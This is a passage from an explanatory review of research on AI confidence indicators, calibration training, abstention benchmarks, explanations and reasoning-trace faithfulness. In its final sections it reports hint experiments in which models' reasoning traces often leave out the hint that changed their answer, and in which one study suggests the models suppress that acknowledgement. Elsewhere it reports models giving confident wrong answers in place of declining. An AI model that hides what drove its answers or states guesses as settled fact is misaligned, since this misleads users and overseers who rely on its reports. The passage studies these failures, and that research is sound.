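The title overstates this contrast. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which is close to the smaller changes in trust. The margins of error include a reduction of about 0.2, so the warnings may have had a small effect on judgment. The study also concerned sycophancy in personal advice, where there is no fact to look up. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat lower trust as proof that a warning has worked.

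General warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, general warnings about false news also lowered belief in true news, and labels on specific headlines reduced belief in false headlines more than general warnings did.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that a disclaimer can even increase trust by making an AI system seem honest, but the evidence is weak. In the study, 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice or information, with or without a disclaimer. They put the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 to 3.40 out of 5, depending on its position, but also at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are clearly a poor measure of influence. The claim about increased trust rests on participants' comments, which may be worth following up in a larger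 experiment.

### What people think "confidence" means

Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence in answers about a medicine's side effects. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what this meant. Some thought a percentage gave the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it gave the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she would not have to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

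These differences affect what users do. If "85% confident" means a 15% chance of error, an answer about a medicine clearly needs checking, but if it means that the system has finished checking, there seems to be little left to do.

A later survey covered 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Respondents most often looked for more information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods. Even so, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 42% for role-play, entertainment or games.

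In one experiment, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw the answer without an indicator, and some saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence in one of four forms: a text label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer together with source icons.

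Researchers randomly flagged answers as high-confidence or low-confidence and asked participants to rate their accuracy on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence flag averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence flag averaged 3.62, a difference of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. But right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the flag affected ratings as much as whether the answer was true. There was no sign that the flag had less effect on wrong answers, so a high-confidence flag made false information somewhat more believable.

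Ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence flag, trust fell by 1.42 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right.

All of these results are ratings of a screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer or could check it. Flags might have more effect on people with a real decision to make. The medical comparison is also complicated because all of its answers advised consulting a healthcare professional, so even the group with no indicator saw a flag.

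People also read confidence into answers that carry no warning. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model assigned to its own answer with the probability people assigned to it after reading the model's explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

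The researchers also had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people's confidence changed accordingly. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improvement came from a simulation based on responses already collected, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

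Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the AI's answers. When they chose a different answer from the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find the right answer themselves. A warning may do little to help such people unless they can look something up or ask someone.

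In an earlier experiment with 404 people, hedged wording did improve participants' accuracy (Kim, Liao and colleagues, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024). First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Kim and colleagues concluded that the exact wording matters and that developers should test it with users.

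### Do flags improve discernment?

Bo and colleagues compared three designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

One group saw only the advice. A second group saw the advice with a reminder to verify it at the end of each piece. A third saw it with the words the model had given a low probability highlighted. The last group saw the model's reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out from that reasoning. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

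| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three designs reduced overreliance in at least some of the comparisons, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured by dividing the first column by the second. Surprisingly, the simplest design did best. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions, but this was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons on this measure (p = 0.04), so it could easily be chance and needs repeating. None of the designs improved the ratio on the jar estimates or significantly improved the accuracy of participants' final answers on either task.

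Highlighting would probably do harm with a more accurate AI. If the figures in the table are taken at face value, highlighting stopped people from following 18% of the wrong advice but also 14% of the right advice. By the formula for user accuracy on yes/no questions, it would therefore help only if the AI were right less than about 56% of the time. The threshold would be even lower for the logic questions, which had five options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

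Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. They had worked on each question before seeing the advice, so someone who sees the AI's answer first may be even less likely to question it.

Highlighting had a different effect in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). In the experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the answers or search the web. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words.

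Shading doubtful words made people agree with the AI more, both when it was right (89%, against 83% without uncertainty information) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). Discernment, the difference in agreement between right and wrong answers, was about 31 points in both groups. Perhaps shading a few words made the rest of the answer look sound, which would be an implied truth effect within a single answer. The experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

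The scores for separate steps did not increase agreement, but they reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked links less often (an average of 0.32 per question, against 0.56 without uncertainty information) and searched the web less often (0.25 against 0.34). They were also less confident in their own answers, so reassurance alone does not explain the drop in checking. Some may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, although the scores came from the same model as the answers and so were not an independent check.

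Encouragingly, participants who saw scores for separate steps searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, while those without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. Participants who saw the step scores made fewer checks but aimed them better. The layout may have contributed as much as the scores, because this group saw the reasoning as a diagram of points for and against the answer, while the others read ordinary text. Still, this group's answers were no more accurate, at 65% compared with 66% in the group without uncertainty information.

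## Training models to say when they may be wrong

A confidence flag is only as reliable as the model's estimate of its own errors. Models do not estimate these well by default, partly because the usual training rewards lucky guesses and gives nothing for "I don't know". Two proposals from 2025 change the reward. One penalises wrong answers, and the other rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. On one demanding test, the best current model gives far fewer wrong answers than the best model of late 2025, but mostly because it knows more. When it does not answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer.

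### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token it could write next. The confidence estimate that takes the least computation is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. But many current models reason at length before they answer. By the time such a model writes "31 March" as its final answer, it has already settled on that date in its reasoning, so the probability of those tokens is close to 1 even if the reasoning was weak. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason token probabilities overstated a reasoning model's accuracy in its tests.

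Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. A user who saw only one of these dates could take it for a fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. Sampling takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and software has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also misses errors that have a stable cause. For example, if the student's chatbot always reads last year's admissions page, it will keep giving 31 March.

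The third method is to have the model state its confidence as a number, such as "85%". The model generates that number the same way as any other text, so the number may bear little relation to accuracy unless the model is trained to make them match. Developers can also train a second model to predict whether the first one's answer is right, but then they have to run two large models.

### Calibration and telling right from wrong

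A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

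The three invented models below each get 80 of 100 questions right. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 | 0 | 0.88 |
| | 20% | 20 | 4 | | |
| C | 100% | 80 | 80 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| | 70% | 20 | 0 | | |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A gives every answer the same figure, which doesn't help its users choose what to check. B gives its low figure to 20 answers, 16 of which are wrong, so its users can check those first. C is overconfident, since none of the answers it rates at 70% are right, but its scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. C's developer could fix the calibration by relabelling 70% as 0%, but no relabelling would help A's users choose which answers to check.

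In real models, too, a method can do better on one of these properties and worse on the other. In the main experiment by Damani and colleagues, token probabilities had the highest AUROC of the methods compared, at 0.72, but a calibration error of 0.36. A classifier trained to predict errors had a much lower calibration error, 0.07, but also a lower AUROC, 0.66. A developer who wants to display a percentage would prefer the classifier, but token probabilities might work better for flagging the most doubtful tenth of answers.

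### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

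Not every chatbot has to make things up. One that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" never would. That leaves the question of why post-training, the second stage of training, which turns a model that imitates text into an assistant, does not teach models to give that reply more often.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

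Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model guesses on those 40 and on average gets 64 right and 36 wrong, while the second declines to answer them and gets 60 right and none wrong. The first ranks higher on accuracy, although most users would be better off with the second.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, but they suspect its graders may still score an answer with some invented content higher than "I don't know".

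They argue that benchmark grading shapes finished models, and did not test this by training models under different grading schemes. But the same incentive often exists within training itself. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rewarded. For questions with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it got 63.0% of questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would produce exactly these figures.

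### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model, in the question itself, that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects this from answering:

**p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)**

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering improves the model's expected score only when its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

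If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. In the example with 100 questions, the guesser's score falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the model that declines still scores 60. The penalty is 1 when t = 0.5 and 9 when t = 0.9.

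Earlier researchers also penalised wrong answers, but mostly without stating the penalty in the instructions. If the confidence threshold for answering, t, is hidden, models that decline more often do better at high thresholds and worse at low ones. If the question states t, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it declines. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*, and testers can check for it by changing t. At t = 0.9, for instance, fewer than 10% of the answers the model gives should be wrong. Researchers have since begun to train models on this rule, with the user choosing the threshold.

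Kalai and colleagues also want the rule built into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They expect a separate test for false answers to have little influence while the major benchmarks all reward guessing. Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because when a search is inconclusive, guessing still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

When a model declines to answer, it hides answers a user could have checked. At t = 0.75, the model withholds an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but a student who can look up the deadline in a minute would probably rather see the date marked as uncertain. The rule also works best for short factual questions. In a biography with forty claims, three of them doubtful, it would help to mark or omit those three, but a score for the whole answer gives no credit for that.

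### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues keep the answer and train the model to state its confidence in it. Let q be the stated confidence, and let the outcome be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

**reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²**

A right answer given with 60% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and a wrong one gets −0.36. At 100% confidence, the rewards are 1 and −1. If the model states confidence q in an answer that has a chance p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for stating 100%. Grading only on whether the answer is right would give an average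 of 0.6 in both cases.

If the reward measured only calibration, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this scores 0, which is less than the average score for an honest attempt with some chance of being right. If the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, replaced the squared gap, an honest 50–50 answer would score about −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

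The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For many questions, the researchers removed one or both, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
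| **Trained task** | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| **Other tasks, average** | | | |
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence term nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Instructing the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had an error of 0.09 even when instructed to skip that analysis.

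The improvement on other tasks is less impressive, though it is more relevant to a chatbot, which gets all kinds of questions. With a calibration error of 0.21, answers given 80% confidence could easily be right only 60% of the time. The AUROC of 0.68 is modest, slightly below that of the weaker flag in the earlier example, which missed most errors. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

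The training task may have made doubt fairly easy to learn, because a model can notice a missing paragraph. An outdated source, such as last year's admissions page, has no such gap to notice. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the confidence term lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate classifier matched that and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). A version first trained on worked examples of uncertainty analysis caught up with the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. It is hard to know how much of this would carry over to the far larger models people use now.

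### Do human ratings favour certainty?

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that this method "rewards confident responses regardless of correctness". That is plausible because raters often can't check an answer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging answers.

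The evidence on the effect of human ratings is mixed, though. OpenAI's charts, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, but they do not isolate the effect of human ratings. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with automatic right-or-wrong grading and no human ratings was enough to make a model overconfident. Damani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on human preferences stated confidence figures that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. According to Kalai and colleagues, training on preferences has also reduced some false answers, such as common misconceptions.

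Product feedback may create a similar pressure. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to users' comments. Users evidently disliked some of the caveats, but the update also toned down overly assertive wording, so they were not simply asking for more certainty. A proper test would show raters the same answers in confident and hedged wording, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, then train one model on each set of preferences.

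### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) recommends "expressing uncertainty" to limit the damage from mistakes, such as a wrong medication dose, and giving users what they need "to make their own informed decisions". An August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises.

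Each instruction in the Model Spec has a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 version as a guideline, the lowest level, and "Do not lie" as one level higher. Users can override a rule at that higher level only explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. A company that instructs its chatbot to sound brisk and decisive might therefore unintentionally stop it from expressing doubt.

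Anthropic treats expressing uncertainty as part of honesty. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should be calibrated and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", even when the evidence conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. They also want Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves by "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" and offering balanced perspectives where relevant.

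The constitution also rules out some hedging. Askell and Carlsmith count deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. They also warn against training Claude always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this is not in the person's interest, because Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. That is a good argument against the blanket advice that Flathers and colleagues found in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. However, the constitution doesn't say how low Claude's confidence should be before it expresses doubt, a choice that the threshold t makes explicit.

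### What current models do when they don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models decline hard factual questions instead of getting them wrong. An automated system wrote 6,000 short-answer questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models could not search the web and were told to answer only if they were confident. Each right answer adds a point and each wrong one subtracts a point, which is the rule from Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

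In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, but the best score has risen from 4.8 to 67. The table breaks down three results. The shares of wrong and unanswered questions are calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and error rates, with some rounding.

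| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all not right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives less than half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus did, on a harder set of questions. This is a big improvement for users, but it comes from knowing more. When Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the older model. This does not prove that it is worse at judging its own knowledge, because the questions it still misses may be the ones where errors are hardest to recognise, but it suggests that declining has not improved nearly as much as recall. About one in eight of the answers Fable 5.2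 gave was wrong, even though it was told to answer only if confident. The rate should be lower for everyday questions and for chatbots that can look things up.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, do much better on this measure, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next at 8%. A low rate is not enough to recommend a model, because one that declines nearly every question will also have a low rate. But the ranking depends heavily on the penalty. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, as it does when t = 0.75, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to 43, and a model with Gemini's 4% rate would beat it by getting just half of the questions right. (Both might decline more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty.) For a question about a drug dose, the higher penalty is surely closer to what a user would want.

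These results measure when models decline to answer, at only one threshold. They do not include the models' stated confidence, so they cannot show whether answers that a model rates at 80% are right 80% of the time.

They also do not establish whether models follow their developers' rules, and both companies acknowledge that their models may not. OpenAI states in the 2025 Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the spec as a target. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

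Anthropic's rule on calibration requires a model's confidence to fit the evidence and its wording to fit its confidence. The 57% figure for Fable 5.2 may suggest a breach of this rule, but a wrong answer stated plainly could come from a failure of either part. Asking the model the same question ten times would help to show which part failed. If the answers give several different dates, each stated as settled fact, the wording doesn't reflect the model's doubt. If all ten give 31 March, the wording probably matches the model's confidence, and the fault lies in how the model weighed the evidence or in the evidence itself.

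## Explanations and reasoning shown with an answer

An explanation may reveal a mistake that a confidence flag misses, such as a wrong date given with high confidence. Designers hope that users who spot a bad reason will reject the answer. In experiments, though, explanations have often made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Explanations help most when they expose the error and checking them takes much less work than solving the problem.

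### What makes an explanation checkable

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 8,633 is prime, and the chatbot says no, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding those factors by hand could take 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89. Checking them takes one multiplication, which would also expose a false pair such as 83 and 103. The explanation makes a check less work (a lower c) and almost certain to catch a false pair (a d close to 1).

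The chatbot could instead explain that most odd numbers of this size are not prime. This is true, but the same reason could be given for 8,641, which is prime, so a user could confirm the reason and still accept a wrong answer.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its standard is *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a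 successful prediction would be.

Even a good explanation may let a user confirm an answer but not refute it. If a chatbot says that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 83 times 103, the user can multiply the two numbers and find that this pair is wrong, but still won't know whether 8,633 is prime. For many questions, no explanation can establish whether the answer is right. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can list the factors it weighed, but the list can't show whether the prediction will come true.

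### Mazes with a visible mistake

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test whether the effort of inspecting an explanation matters. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

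Highlighting had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), but reduced it in large ones (50 × 50). People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can trace a given route through it, so highlighting saves little time. In a large maze, tracing a route is much quicker than searching for one.

Some participants saw the same route as written directions ("left, up, right..."). The directions worked no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace every step on the maze to find the mistake. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for a correct answer on each large maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, as the rule p·d·L > c would predict.

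In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But a program that can mark the exact point of an error has already detected the error, and would do better to correct the answer. The ordinary highlighting is a fairer test, though a chatbot's wrong answers don't always have such a visible fault. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports Vasconcelos's view that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are substantially easier to verify than the task is to do.

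### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the explanations chatbots give by default, which are a few sentences of supporting detail. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

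Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

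These numbers are small, so Kim and colleagues followed up with a preregistered experiment on 308 people. The questions were yes/no or two-choice, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, covering every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

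The first three columns of figures below show how often participants agreed with right answers, how often they agreed with wrong ones, and the difference between the two rates. The last two show the user accuracy that the formula gives for those rates, assuming the rates would stay the same with a more accurate chatbot.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | User accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | User accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
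|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Kim and colleagues found that without explanations or sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because they kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

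Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The paper reports no significant difference between the two increases, so the small improvement in discernment could be chance. Participants' ratings give little sign that they could tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to 28.2% after a right answer and from 65.3% to 27.6% after a wrong one.

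Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, and this difference was significant. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. On these figures, people given both would be more accurate than people given sources alone whenever the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, even though they would accept more of its errors. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people in every group would be more accurate still if they accepted every answer.

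Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Of the clicks on a wrong answer's sources, 63% ended with the user still accepting that answer.

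The conditions also favoured sources. All the pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers.

### Contradictions and omissions

Some wrong explanations helped users. Kim and colleagues used 12 wrong explanations, three of which contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction was a reliable sign of error.

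People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, about 73% when there was no explanation, and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, even though one simple comparison would have exposed the error. The contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. They arose naturally in only three questions, so other features of those questions may also have contributed to the difference.

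An explanation can also mislead by leaving things out, and readers find this harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of an AI's judgment, with step-by-step reasoning, of whether someone's behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to add a single type of error. They asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

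| Reasoning shown | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No added error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People reported errors even less often when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely", though these words barely changed how much they agreed with the judgment. Moral judgments are an unusual test because they often have no agreed answer. Being asked about errors probably made participants more alert than ordinary chatbot users, who may notice errors less often than these detection rates suggest.

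Park and colleagues also examined unedited reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common fault. The student's chatbot has this fault when it cites three correct past deadlines but omits the change to this year's calendar.

### Does a reasoning trace show what produced the answer?

Nine of the 16 people in the think-aloud study thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer. A *reasoning trace*, the text a model generates before answering, is more likely to describe how the model reached its answer, because that text is part of the input the model uses to generate the answer. But the trace can still omit things that influenced the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer.

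In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another option. If the model switches to that option, they look for an acknowledgement of the hint in its trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Young found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

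The share of traces that acknowledged the hint also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study that Young set out to extend had found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. The choice of judge also affects the rate. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3% with one automated judge and 98.9% with another method.

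Users may see less of a model's reasoning than researchers examine in these tests. Young searched the traces and final answers for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement of the hint, though final answers normally leave out much of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a person who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Many products show a summary of the trace instead of the full text, and a summary can leave out the sentence that mentions the hint.

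Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace may be incomplete, rather than unfaithful, when it omits a hint. A model's computation is spread across many parts of the network, so any readable account has to leave some of it out. In their main tests, on three small models, at least 80% of traces failed the hint test. But replacing those traces with an ellipsis often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. The traces had therefore contributed to the answers without mentioning the hint.

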